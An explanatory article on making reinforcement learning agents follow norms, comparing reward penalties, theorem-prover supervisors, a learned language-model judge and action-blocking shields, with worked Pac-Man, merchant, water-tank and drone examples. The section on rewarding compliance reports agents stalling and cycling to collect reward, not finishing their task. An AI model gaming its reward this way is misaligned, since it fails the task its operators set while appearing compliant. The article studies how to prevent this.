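# Norms as reward penalties or hard constraints in reinforcement learning agents

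## Learning agents, norms and violations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers have used it for robots, self-driving cars and the program that beat the world champion at Go. The agent is guided only by its rewards, so someone has to build in any rules it should follow, such as stopping at red lights, keeping off private roads or leaving certain trees standing. Researchers differ over how to do this. The obvious way is to subtract reward whenever the agent breaks a rule, but the agent can still break the rule and accept the penalty. Another is to remove forbidden actions from the agent's choices, which fails when every available action breaks a rule. Other methods keep the rule separate from the reward, as a limit or as a goal that ranks above it.

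### How the agent learns

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes the current situation, such as a car's position and speed and the colour of the traffic light. An action is something the agent can do in that state. The transition function $Pr(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward function assigns a number to that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

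A policy is the agent's way of behaving, a map from each state to an action (or to a probability for each action). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time $t$ is the discounted sum of rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 counts as 90 if it arrives one step from now and about 35 if it arrives ten steps from now.

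Q-learning, the method behind most of the experiments on norms, estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action: the return the agent can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step the agent corrects its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In a maze game, for example, a food pellet earns 10 points and every step loses 1 point. The agent currently values "go east" at 5. It goes east, eats a pellet and collects $10 - 1 = 9$ points, landing in a cell where its best action has a value of 20. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this experience gives a value of $9 + 0.9 \times 20 = 27$. That is 22 more than the old estimate, so the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way, to 7.2. If the agent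 ate a ghost worth 200 points instead, the same calculation would give $199 + 18 = 217$, and the new estimate would be 26.2. The update distinguishes eating a ghost from eating a pellet only by the size of the reward.

Q-learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns from the results of its actions without needing to know the transition probabilities. Some methods of imposing norms do need a model, including shields, which compute in advance which actions to block. In small environments the agent stores its Q-values in a table, while in large ones a neural network estimates them, an approach called deep reinforcement learning.

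An agent has to experiment, because if it always took the action with the highest estimated value, it might never discover that another was better. A common method is to take a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ during training and the action with the highest estimate otherwise, as *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) also describes.

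### Kinds of norm

A norm is a rule that makes an action or outcome obligatory, forbidden or permitted, often only under a condition. It differs from a physical limit. A wall stops a car, whereas a speed limit sets out what the driver ought to do and is still the speed limit after she has broken it. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, put the difference this way: norms define ideal behaviour and not actual behaviour. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent has several reward functions at once.)

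The two basic forms of norm are the obligation ("stop at a red light") and the prohibition ("do not proceed at a red light"). Logicians write $O(p)$ for "$p$ is obligatory" and treat a prohibition of $p$ as an obligation of not-$p$, so which form to use is largely a matter of convenience. Most norms are conditional. $O(p \mid q)$ means that $p$ is obligatory when $q$ holds, as in "if pedestrians are present at a crossing, stop", which does not apply when the crossing is empty.

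In this literature, a permission is usually an exception to a prohibition. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives an example that also involves constitutive, or "counts as", norms. Traffic law forbids proceeding at a red light but permits turning right at one if it is safe. To treat the permission as an exception to the prohibition, a machine needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a definition of safety, for example that moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe.

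A car is waiting at the red light, with a cyclist 80 centimetres from its path. Turning right would bring the car within a metre of the cyclist, which counts as unsafe, so the permission to turn right does not apply. Turning right also counts as proceeding, so the prohibition on proceeding does apply. If the cyclist were absent and nothing else made the turn unsafe, the permission would override the prohibition. Even with four short rules, whether one action is allowed depends on a chain of inferences, and a programmer who listed every forbidden combination of state and action by hand could easily miss a step.

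Other norms apply over a period of time. A maintenance obligation begins at some trigger and requires a condition to hold continuously until a deadline. For example, a driver must keep the headlights on from entering a tunnel until leaving it. An achievement obligation requires only that something happen at least once before the deadline, as when a driver has ten minutes after parking to buy a ticket. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a study of agents that learn norms from one another's behaviour, makes the same distinction between "Don't empty the apple orchard" and "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps".

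The distinction matters for learning because a driver can break the headlight rule many times in one tunnel, each time at an identifiable moment, but can break the parking rule only once, when the tenth minute runs out without a ticket. No single action in those ten minutes is the violation. The state also has to include some memory of earlier events, because a snapshot of the street at minute ten doesn't show whether the driver bought a ticket at minute four.

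A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when someone has violated another obligation. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of the work by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, gives a driving example. A driver must always keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind, but if the car behind is closer than that, the driver must slow down to open up more space in front. The second rule applies only when the first has been violated, so an agent that could not violate any rule would have no use for it.

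Informally, an agent commits a violation when it fails to do something obligatory in its situation or does something forbidden. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) makes this precise for a logic in which a computer derives conclusions from facts and rules. A violation occurs when the rules prove that $p$ is obligatory and do not prove that $p$ is the case. The second condition is deliberately weaker than proving that $p$ is false, so a driver who ought to signal is in violation if nothing establishes that she did. The relevant facts include those derived from "counts as" norms. For example, "the car turned right" conflicts with "do not proceed" only once a norm establishes that turning right counts as proceeding.

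### The labelling function

A learning agent receives an array of pixels or a list of coordinates and speeds, while the norms refer to facts like "at a red light" or "pedestrian present". The labelling function connects the two by mapping each state to the set of such facts that are true in it, so a given camera frame might yield {at red light, cyclist within 1 metre}. In some versions it takes the action as well as the state, because many norms concern what the agent does rather than the state it reaches.

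A labelling function is a much lighter requirement than a model of the environment, as Neufeld pointed out in 2022, because it reports what is true now and need not predict anything. Outside a game, it is still a strong assumption. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler suggest that object detection from images could supply the labels, but concede that a noisy labelling function would lead to unwarranted punishments and missed ones, which would slow learning and produce a worse policy. The rival approaches have much the same weakness, since a device that stops a car at red lights fails if it mistakes a red light for a green one.

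### Violations during training and after it

A count of violations means little unless we know when they were counted. Agents explore during training, and some of that exploration breaks norms. Neufeld and colleagues trained a Pac-Man agent on one simple prohibition for 2.5 million steps. An agent that chose a random action 5% of the time would make about 125,000 random moves over such a run. Neufeld and colleagues measured their reported violation rates after training, when 20 independently trained policies each played 10,000 games, so the rates exclude any violations during training.

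Ignoring violations during training is harmless in a simulator, but not when a robot learns in a real warehouse. An agent that starts with no knowledge and learns from penalties has to break a norm to learn that breaking it is penalised. A device that blocks forbidden actions can prevent violations during learning too, if it is in place from the start. It can also be added after training, but then it has no effect on earlier violations. Neufeld distinguishes two uses of a normative supervisor, a module that derives from the norms which actions are allowed. Online compliance checking filters the choices of an agent that has already been trained, while norm-guided reinforcement learning uses the supervisor's judgements to punish the agent during training.

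### Pac-Man with norms

Most of the evidence comes from two games. Noothigattu and colleagues used a version of Pac-Man from a Berkeley course on artificial intelligence. They showed the agent examples of play in which Pac-Man did not eat ghosts, so that it could infer the constraint. A second component then chose, at each moment, between the policy learned from these examples and one that simply maximised the score. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) reports that a single adjustable setting determined whether Pac-Man left the ghosts alone or collected more points.

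Later researchers kept the game and wrote the norm down explicitly. In the version that Neufeld and colleagues use, Pac-Man moves through a maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets, two "power pellets" and two ghosts that wander at random. Each food pellet earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. Clearing the maze wins the game and earns 500 points, while running into a ghost loses the game and subtracts 500. But after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. The maximum score is 1,795: 550 points for food, 500 for the win and 800 for eating four ghosts, minus 55 for steps.

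The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, so it puts up to 800 of those points out of reach. Agents that had no norms to follow ate about 3.7 ghosts a game. Neufeld and colleagues then add further norms, which between them cover most of the kinds described above:

| Norm | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| vegan | prohibition | eat no ghosts |
| permBlue | permission as exception | eating the blue ghost is allowed |
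| hungry | achievement obligation | eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
| penalty | contrary-to-duty obligation | after eating a ghost, stop for one turn |

Combining the vegan and permBlue norms produces the "vegetarian" Pac-Man. The vegan and hungry norms conflict directly, and Pac-Man can satisfy both only by never scoring 100 points. The table doesn't include "counts as" norms, but Neufeld's 2022 paper does. Its rules require Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and define what that involves, and the resulting agent behaves just like the vegan one.

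Comparing results across papers requires some care because the mazes differ. Neufeld and colleagues note that several earlier studies used a larger maze, in which ghosts are easier to avoid.

### The travelling merchant

The other game, from *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024), is a trading journey. The agent is a merchant that crosses a map from its home to a market, gathering wood from trees and ore from rocks. It earns reward for what it gathers and for what it unloads at the market, and loses reward if it unloads anywhere else. Some cells are dangerous, and bandits attack there. The merchant can end an attack by fighting or by unloading its goods, which counts as negotiating. It can also try to escape, but in this version that always fails. The labels record the type of cell, whether an attack is under way, whether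 the sun has set and what the merchant is carrying.

With no norms, the trained merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights its way through. The norms conflict with this behaviour in several ways. A "pacifist" merchant must stay out of dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, must negotiate. To test the contrary-to-duty obligation to negotiate, the researchers force the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so it cannot avoid the first dangerous area but can avoid the second. An "environmentally friendly" merchant may not take wood unless it is carrying none. An "early" merchant must reach the market before sundown, even if the quicker route has fewer resources.

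Neufeld and colleagues work through a miniature map with one tree and one rock, where a merchant earns 50 points for extracting each resource and 100 for each at the market. Starting from the dangerous area, a merchant that leaves the tree alone collects a task return of $50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10}$, while one that takes both resources collects $50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10}$. At a discount factor of 0.9, these returns are 75.4 and 143.0, so a ban on felling the tree reduces the merchant's task return by nearly half.

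If the merchant's owner still wants the tree left standing, she can subtract reward for felling it and try to make the penalty large enough to deter the agent. She can disable the extract action wherever there is a tree. Or she can count felled trees separately and train the agent to keep that count low, however much it earns. Should a norm be a penalty that the agent weighs against other rewards, a limit on what it can do, or a separate objective?

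## The case for penalties in the reward

Subtracting reward when the merchant fells a tree requires the least work of the owner's options. She needs to detect the felling and choose the size of the penalty. The merchant then trains with the same algorithm on the same map, and only its reward is different.

She doesn't need a model of the environment, since a penalty responds to what the merchant has just done. The labelling function is enough.

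Because the penalty is part of the reward, the agent also plans around it. Q-learning passes values back from later steps to earlier ones, so at a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 100 three steps ahead lowers the value of the present choice by about 73. When Neufeld and colleagues subtracted 50 points from the "early" merchant for missing its sundown deadline, it learned to take the shorter, less profitable route, although no step on the longer route breaks the norm until the sun sets. The agent has more trouble learning when the penalty comes long after the choice that caused it. Neufeld and colleagues failed to train a good Pac-Man agent from images on conflicting norms, and they blame such a delay.

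The method also works with almost any learning algorithm, since it changes only the reward the algorithm receives. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) introduced this way of attaching rules to an agent in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, and they treat the agent as a black box. They trained their agents with Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and gave the same rule to two that played Breakout, a game in which the player knocks down a wall of bricks with a ball. One agent could only move its paddle, while the other could also fire at the bricks. Both learned to follow the rule, which was to clear the columns from left to right. Neufeld and colleagues have since used penalties with deep Q-networks, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values, and with proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly. They took both algorithms from a standard software library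 and kept almost all the default settings.

Each norm can have its own penalty. The "pacifist" merchant loses 5 points for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to negotiate when bandits attack it there. The researchers found these numbers by trial and error, though a later method computes them from a ranking of the norms. If a penalty is too small, the agent may break the norm anyway.

### From a norm to a penalty

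Detecting a felled tree is easy, but many norms depend on what happened earlier. A designer who works out by hand when to apply each penalty is likely to make mistakes. Neufeld and colleagues instead write one formula for each norm and derive the timing of the penalties from it. They call the formulas and penalties together a normative restraining bolt.

Each formula is a violation specification, which becomes true when the agent breaks the norm. The language is linear temporal logic over finite traces. A trace is a list of the facts that hold at each step of a run, here including the action the agent takes, and the logic adds a few operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The most useful one is $\Diamond$, "eventually". For the rule "if a pedestrian is present, stop", the violation specification is

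$$\Diamond(\text{pedestrian} \land \lnot\text{stop})$$

which is true of a trace if, at some step, a pedestrian is present and the car does not stop. Norms with deadlines need the operator $U$, "until". The driver who must buy a ticket within ten minutes of parking violates the norm if $\Diamond(\text{parks} \land (\lnot\text{ticket}\; U\; \text{expired}))$ is true: at some step she parks, and from then on she has no ticket until the time expires.

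Software can translate any such formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the facts one step at a time and moves between states according to a table. Some states are accepting, and the automaton reaches one exactly when the formula becomes true. The pedestrian automaton has two states, "clear" and "violated", and moves to "violated" when it reads "pedestrian" without "stop". The parking automaton has three states and starts in "nothing due". It moves to "ticket due" when the driver parks without a ticket, then back to "nothing due" if she buys one or to "violated" if the time runs out first.

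The agent's state also includes the automaton's current state. The agent can then distinguish a car parked at minute nine with a ticket due from one with nothing due, and learn to act differently in each case. With $N$ norms, the enlarged state is $(q_1, \dots, q_N, s)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $q_i$ is the state of the automaton for norm $i$. Since the $q_i$ record everything about the past that affects the penalties, the problem is again a Markov decision process, and ordinary Q-learning applies.

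Tracking each norm's automaton enlarges the agent's state space. If each automaton has two states, ten norms multiply the number of states by up to 1,024. In their deep-learning version, Neufeld and colleagues feed the automaton states to the neural network as extra inputs, so each new norm adds only a few.

The penalty itself comes from a modified reward:

$$R'(q_1,\dots,q_N,s,a) = R(s,a) - \sum_{i:\ \delta_i(q_i,\,L(s,a)) \in F_i} r_i$$

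Here $R(s,a)$ is the task reward, $L(s,a)$ is the set of facts the labelling function returns, $\delta_i$ is the table of moves for automaton $i$, $F_i$ is its set of accepting states, and $r_i$ is the penalty for norm $i$. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus the penalty for every automaton that has just reached an accepting state.

Once a formula that begins with "eventually" becomes true, it stays true for the rest of the run, so its automaton never leaves the accepting state. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each penalty so that it can detect later violations.

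Suppose that a car earns 2 points for each step on which it drives and nothing when it stops, and that failing to stop for a pedestrian costs 50:

| Step | Pedestrian present? | Action | Automaton reaches | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | drive | clear | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | yes | stop | clear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | drive | violated, then reset | 2 | 50 | −48 |
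| 4 | no | drive | clear | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | yes | drive | violated, then reset | 2 | 50 | −48 |
| 6 | no | stop | clear | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The car breaks the norm twice and is penalized twice, for a total of −92 before discounting. Without the reset, the automaton would stay in "violated" from step 3 onwards and the car would be penalized at steps 3, 4, 5 and 6, including 50 points for driving on an empty road. Worse, the penalty at step 5 would be the same whether or not the car stopped for the second pedestrian, so it would have no reason to stop.

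The reset works differently for maintenance obligations, such as the headlight rule for tunnels. The automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so a driver who enters with the lights on and then drives three steps without them receives three penalties. If it returned to its initial state instead, it would no longer record that the car was in the tunnel, and the driver could continue without headlights after a single penalty.

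The choice of trigger still matters. When a car enters with its lights already off, the automaton goes straight from the initial state to the accepting one, and the rule then returns it to the initial state. If the trigger is the moment of entry, the car receives one penalty and no more for the rest of the tunnel, even if its lights stay off. If the trigger is being in the tunnel, it holds at every step, so the car keeps receiving penalties while its lights are off.

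### Exceptions and secondary duties

A permission works as a reward that cancels a penalty. The "environmentally friendly" merchant loses 100 points whenever it extracts wood from a tree, but receives 100 points if it does so while carrying no wood. It therefore has a net loss only when it extracts wood while already carrying some. In Neufeld and colleagues' experiment, the trained merchant extracted wood exactly once. The reward and the penalty have to match. With a reward of 120, the merchant would gain 20 points from its first tree before selling any wood.

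Contrary-to-duty obligations show why each norm needs its own formula. If a designer combined the pacifist merchant's two norms in one formula (never be in a dangerous area, and if attacked in one, negotiate), entering a dangerous area would make the formula permanently false, so the second norm would have no effect. With separate penalties, the merchant loses 5 points for being there and a further 120 if it is under attack and does anything other than unload its goods. When the researchers forced it through the first dangerous area, it unloaded. It went around the second, where it had a choice, even though it would have found more resources by going through.

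This result depended on the reset. Without it, the merchant would have kept receiving penalties for the first dangerous area wherever it went, and avoiding the second would not have reduced them.

The negotiation norm also depends on a change to the original restraining bolt. De Giacomo and colleagues' automata read only facts about the state of the world, but "unload" is an action, so Neufeld and colleagues let the automata read the agent's actions as well.

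### Why rewarding compliance goes wrong

The original restraining bolt offered rewards for following a rule. De Giacomo and colleagues took the name from *Star Wars*, in which owners fit their droids with restraining bolts to limit what they can do. One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can navigate the room and deliver things, but it can't tell the guests apart or remember who has had what. The rule is to serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors.

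The bolt is a separate program that uses its own sensors to identify each guest, estimate their age and track what they have received. It sends the robot only the extra reward and the state of the automaton, so the robot can learn to follow a rule about age without perceiving anyone's age. In a simulated party with two guests, it learned to do so in about a minute. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that an agent will satisfy the rule during training or afterwards, and they point out that a designer can write rules that no agent could satisfy.

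Once the robot has served every guest, the formula becomes true and the training run stops, so the robot has no reason to linger. Most norms have no such end point. "If a pedestrian is present, stop" applies for as long as the car is on the road, and its compliance specification (a formula that is true as long as the agent follows the norm) is $\Box(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \text{stop})$, where $\Box$ means "always". In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the specification holds at every step on an empty road. An agent rewarded each time it holds will collect that reward whatever it does there. According to AIhub, the agent might learn to prolong its journey instead of reaching its destination. In their experiments, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles for this reason.

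They use the miniature map with one tree and one rock to show that choosing a better reward may not help. The merchant earns $r$ points for every step on which it has not just felled the tree. It can follow the norm and take only the rock's ore to market, or it can take both resources. It can also stay in the dangerous area and keep trying in vain to escape. After 15 attempts the run ends with a loss of 50 points, but until then the merchant collects $r$ at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three strategies have the following returns:

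| Reward $r$ per compliant step | Leave the tree and finish | Fell the tree and finish | Stay in the dangerous area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401.0 | **435.9** | 386.8 |
| 80 | 596.4 | 611.6 | **625.0** |
| 110 | 791.8 | 787.3 | **863.2** |

With a small reward, the merchant does best to fell the tree. With a large one, it does best to stall. The changeover comes at about 73.6, and at no value is it best to leave the tree and finish the journey. Neufeld and colleagues derive the two conditions exactly. For leaving the tree to beat felling it, $r$ must exceed $50 + 100\gamma^6$, which is 103.14. For leaving the tree to beat stalling, $r$ must be less than

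$$\frac{50 + 100\gamma^{8} + 50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^{8}\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4)}$$

which is 59.99. No number satisfies both.

If the owner instead subtracts $r$ points for felling the tree and gives nothing for leaving it, the merchant's return is 75.4 for leaving the tree, $143.0 - 0.656r$ for felling it and −10.3 for stalling. Leaving the tree is best for every $r$ above 103.14. The lower limit is unchanged, and there is no longer an upper limit.

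A different discount factor might fix the reward scheme, but Neufeld and colleagues reply that the designer may already have tuned the discount factor to the task. A better objection is that De Giacomo and colleagues allow a rule to refer to the end of a run, so the bolt could reward the merchant only once, on arrival, if the tree was still standing. That would remove the reason to stall, since a later reward is worth less. But the reward would then be all or nothing, so on a map with several trees, a merchant that had felled one could fell the rest without losing any more reward. Penalties for each violation avoid both problems.

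The idea behind these penalties is older than reinforcement learning. In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining an act as obligatory when failing to do it necessarily brings a sanction. In a normative restraining bolt, the sanction is a numerical penalty in the agent's reward. Neufeld and colleagues note that a 2024 deep-learning method by Xiao, Li and Wang still uses the older approach of rewarding compliance, and argue that its agents have the same tendency to procrastinate.

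### Who decides that a violation has occurred

The test for whether an agent has broken a norm needn't be a formula. Neufeld uses a theorem prover to check, after each action in training, whether the norms forbid that action in the current state. If they do, the agent receives a penalty, which her method keeps separate from the task reward as a second objective.

When the car is at the red light with a cyclist nearby, the prover derives the verdict from the rules. To get the same verdict from a temporal formula, a designer would have to work through the chain of rules herself and write the result into the formula, and Neufeld argues that this step introduces human error. The prover handles obligations with one additional rule, that the agent can do only one thing at a time, so if stopping is obligatory, every other action is forbidden.

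The prover slows training because it has to run again at each new state, whereas an automaton only looks up its next move in a table. Neufeld and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring formulas, and add that the prover method does not account for norms that apply over time, such as the one about parking. A prover therefore suits a dense set of definitions and exceptions, while formulas are better for deadlines.

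Both methods require someone to write the norms down. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a language model that has learned them from examples. The examples came from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. The model takes a description of an action and gives two scores, $L_{\text{norm}}$ for acceptable behaviour and $L_{\lnot\text{norm}}$ for unacceptable behaviour. It correctly classified up to 90% of the comic's examples, and 83% and 85% of the examples in two other collections of text.

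In one version of their method, the agent's reward is the task reward multiplied by the difference between the scores:

$$R = R^{\text{env}} \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\lnot\text{norm}})$$

If an action earns 2 points for the task and scores 0.5 for acceptable and 2 for unacceptable, its reward is $2 \times (0.5 - 2) = -3$, so the agent loses points for making progress in an unacceptable way. In a simpler version, the agent multiplies its task reward by $L_{\text{norm}}$ alone.

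Al Nahian and colleagues tested these agents in small text-based games. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery. The quick way is to beat up an informant and shoot the robber, while the slower way is to do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender. An agent that learned from the task reward alone took the violent route, but agents trained with either version of the modified reward almost always took the peaceful one.

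The results were much worse in a game about a post office clerk, who earns reward for finding and stamping forms and loses some whenever she helps a customer. The agents with modified rewards learned to help almost nobody. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the reward for good behaviour was too small to make up for the lost task reward. Another likely cause is the formula, in which an action that earns nothing for the task gives a product of zero, however kind it is, so the agent gains nothing directly by helping. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a third game, about a sports team getting ready to play, the agent with the simpler version chose considerate actions about 40% of the time even though the task didn't require them.

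A third kind of agent did better at the post office. It kept the reward unchanged and used the model's scores to re-rank the available actions at each step. It was two to six times as likely to act considerately as the others, and its task score was about 40% of the highest any agent achieved. This counts against penalties, at least in this multiplied form, because changing the agent's choice of action worked where changing its reward had failed.

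The learned judge was also sensitive to wording. Fifty crowd workers wrote descriptions of the actions, and Al Nahian and colleagues trained agents on three different sets of these descriptions. With two of the sets, the superhero strongly preferred the peaceful route. With the third, the model misjudged some of the descriptions and the agent learned a mixture of good and bad behaviour. An error in a learned judge may show up only in what the agent does, whereas a person can find an error in a formula by reading it.

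### When the norms change

When a norm changes, an agent whose learned values reflect the old penalty can't simply drop it. If the merchant's owner decides that felling the tree is now acceptable, the merchant will still avoid it. Neufeld and colleagues concede that the 2024 version of normative restraining bolts required retraining whenever a norm changed.

Their 2025 version largely removes the problem by learning a separate Q-function for each norm, which estimates how many violations to expect, with later ones counting for less. The agent combines these estimates with the task's Q-function only when it chooses an action, multiplying each by its norm's penalty. The designer can switch a norm off by setting its penalty to zero and switch it back on by restoring the old value.

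On the miniature map, a merchant standing at the tree can expect a further task return of 156.3 if it fells the tree and 53.1 if it moves on. Felling the tree is one violation, so a penalty weight of 110 reduces the value of felling to $156.3 - 110 = 46.3$, and the merchant moves on. If the weight is set to zero, the merchant fells the tree, without any retraining.

The switch works only for norms the agent has already learned in the same environment. A new norm still needs its own Q-function, which has to be trained. The 2026 deep-learning version has no switch. Neufeld and colleagues went back to a single reward because they knew of no standard deep-learning library that supported several objectives at once. The agent therefore learns one combined value for the task and all the norms, so there is no separate weight to set to zero.

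## The case for shields that block actions

A shield is meant to prevent every violation of a rule, including those an agent would otherwise commit while learning that they are penalized. Before training, a program uses a formal statement of the rule and a model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to a violation. The shield blocks those actions at every step, both during and after training. If the model is right, the agent never breaks the rule, however little it has learned.

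The shield also does not depend on how the agent learns. It needs only the current facts and the agent's proposed action, so it works the same way for a small table of Q-values as for a neural network that nobody can interpret. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a division of labour between the shield and the agent. In its example of a self-driving car, formal rules keep the car in its lane, within the speed limit and stationary at red lights, while the agent learns from its rewards to drive quickly and smoothly.

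Penalties offer no such assurance, even after training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that has stopped exploring and takes the actions it rates best may still break the rule.

### From a rule to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method using the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use as little energy as possible, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

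The designer first writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, the language of the violation specifications in restraining bolts. The requirement on the level is $\Box(\text{level} > 0) \land \Box(\text{level} < 100)$. The requirement on closing the valve uses the operator $X$, "at the next step":

$$\Box\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

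If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it has to stay closed for the two seconds after that. A matching formula covers opening. The whole rule has to be a safety rule, meaning that any run that breaks it does so at a definite step, and no later step can undo the violation. Prohibitions and deadlines qualify, but contrary-to-duty obligations fit badly because they apply only after a violation, which a working shield prevents.

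Software then translates the rule into a safety automaton. This is the same kind of machine that tracks violations in a restraining bolt, except that its accepting states are those where the agent has kept the rule so far. A violation moves the automaton to an error state.

The designer supplies a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes how the environment can respond to the agent's actions. In the tank example, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres each second the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre each second it is closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities and nothing about energy. It may include events that never happen, but it must include every event that could happen.

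Next, the program combines the two automata into a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent who controls the environment. Each game state consists of one state from each automaton, and the tank's game has 602 states. On each turn, the opponent picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the safety automaton ever reaches its error state.

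The program then finds the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. It starts with a list of the states in which the rule is already broken, then repeatedly adds every state in which each of the agent's actions would let the opponent reach a state on the list. When there is nothing left to add, the states not on the list form $W$. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the game.

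The shield itself is a rule for reading off the allowed actions. In game state $g$, with current observation $l$, it allows

$$\lambda(g,l) = \{\,a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\,\}$$

where $\delta$ gives the next state of the game. Every state in $W$ has at least one such action, so an agent that starts in $W$ always has something it may do.

For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of the fastest inflow with no outflow would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, which is acceptable, but from 94 to 100, which is not. The valve also has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later. Between these limits, the agent can look for the cheapest way to heat the water, as long as it holds each valve setting for three seconds.

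### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Blocking any action that could break the rule at the next step would avoid all this work, but it can fail, as a small grid example shows. The grid has wind, as in the 2025 article by Könighofer and colleagues, where a southwest wind can push a delivery drone off course.

The drone flies over a grid with columns 1 to 5 and rows A to D, and it can go north or east. Going north moves it up one cell and going east moves it right one cell, but in either case a gust may carry it diagonally to the northeast instead. Buildings fill cells 5A, 5B and 5C, and the rule is that the drone must not fly into them. The flight ends safely when the drone reaches row D.

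Working backwards, the program first adds 4A and 4B to its list, because from either cell both actions could put the drone in column 5. It doesn't add 4C, where going north leads to row D with or without a gust. On the next pass it adds 3A, since north could lead to 4B and east could lead to 4A or 4B. A further pass finds nothing more. The shield therefore allows these actions:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
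|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | end | end | end | end | end |
| C | north, east | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| B | north, east | north, east | north | none | building |
| A | north, east | north | none | none | building |

In 4C, the shield blocks east one step before a possible crash, and a filter that checked only the next step would do the same. Further from the buildings, the two differ. The simple filter would let the drone go east from 2A, since no building is near. Suppose the drone reaches 3A, then goes north and a gust carries it to 4B. Both actions there could end in a crash, so the filter has no safe action to allow. The shield prevents this by blocking the move east from 2A. With the shield, the drone never enters the three cells marked "none" unless it starts there.

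### Before or after the agent's choice

The designer can place the shield before or after the agent's decision. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces it with an allowed one if it is forbidden.

Pre-shielding leaves the final choice to the agent, but it works only with learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, such as versions of deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished training.

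A post-shield complicates the learning, though. Suppose the drone in 2A chooses east, the shield sends it north, and the step earns −1. The agent can update its estimate for north with −1 as usual, but it is less clear what it should record for east. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The agent can record a punishment for east, say −10, and so learn to avoid it without ever flying there. Or it can record −1 for east as well. East is then equivalent to north in that cell, and the agent may keep choosing it, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing it.

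The shield has to stay in place after training in both cases, because even punishing the agent doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues now recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield executed rather than the one the agent chose, since otherwise the agent loses the connection between an action and its result.

An agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first one it allows. If the drone ranks east first and north second, and the shield blocks east, the drone goes north and can update its estimates for both actions after a single step.

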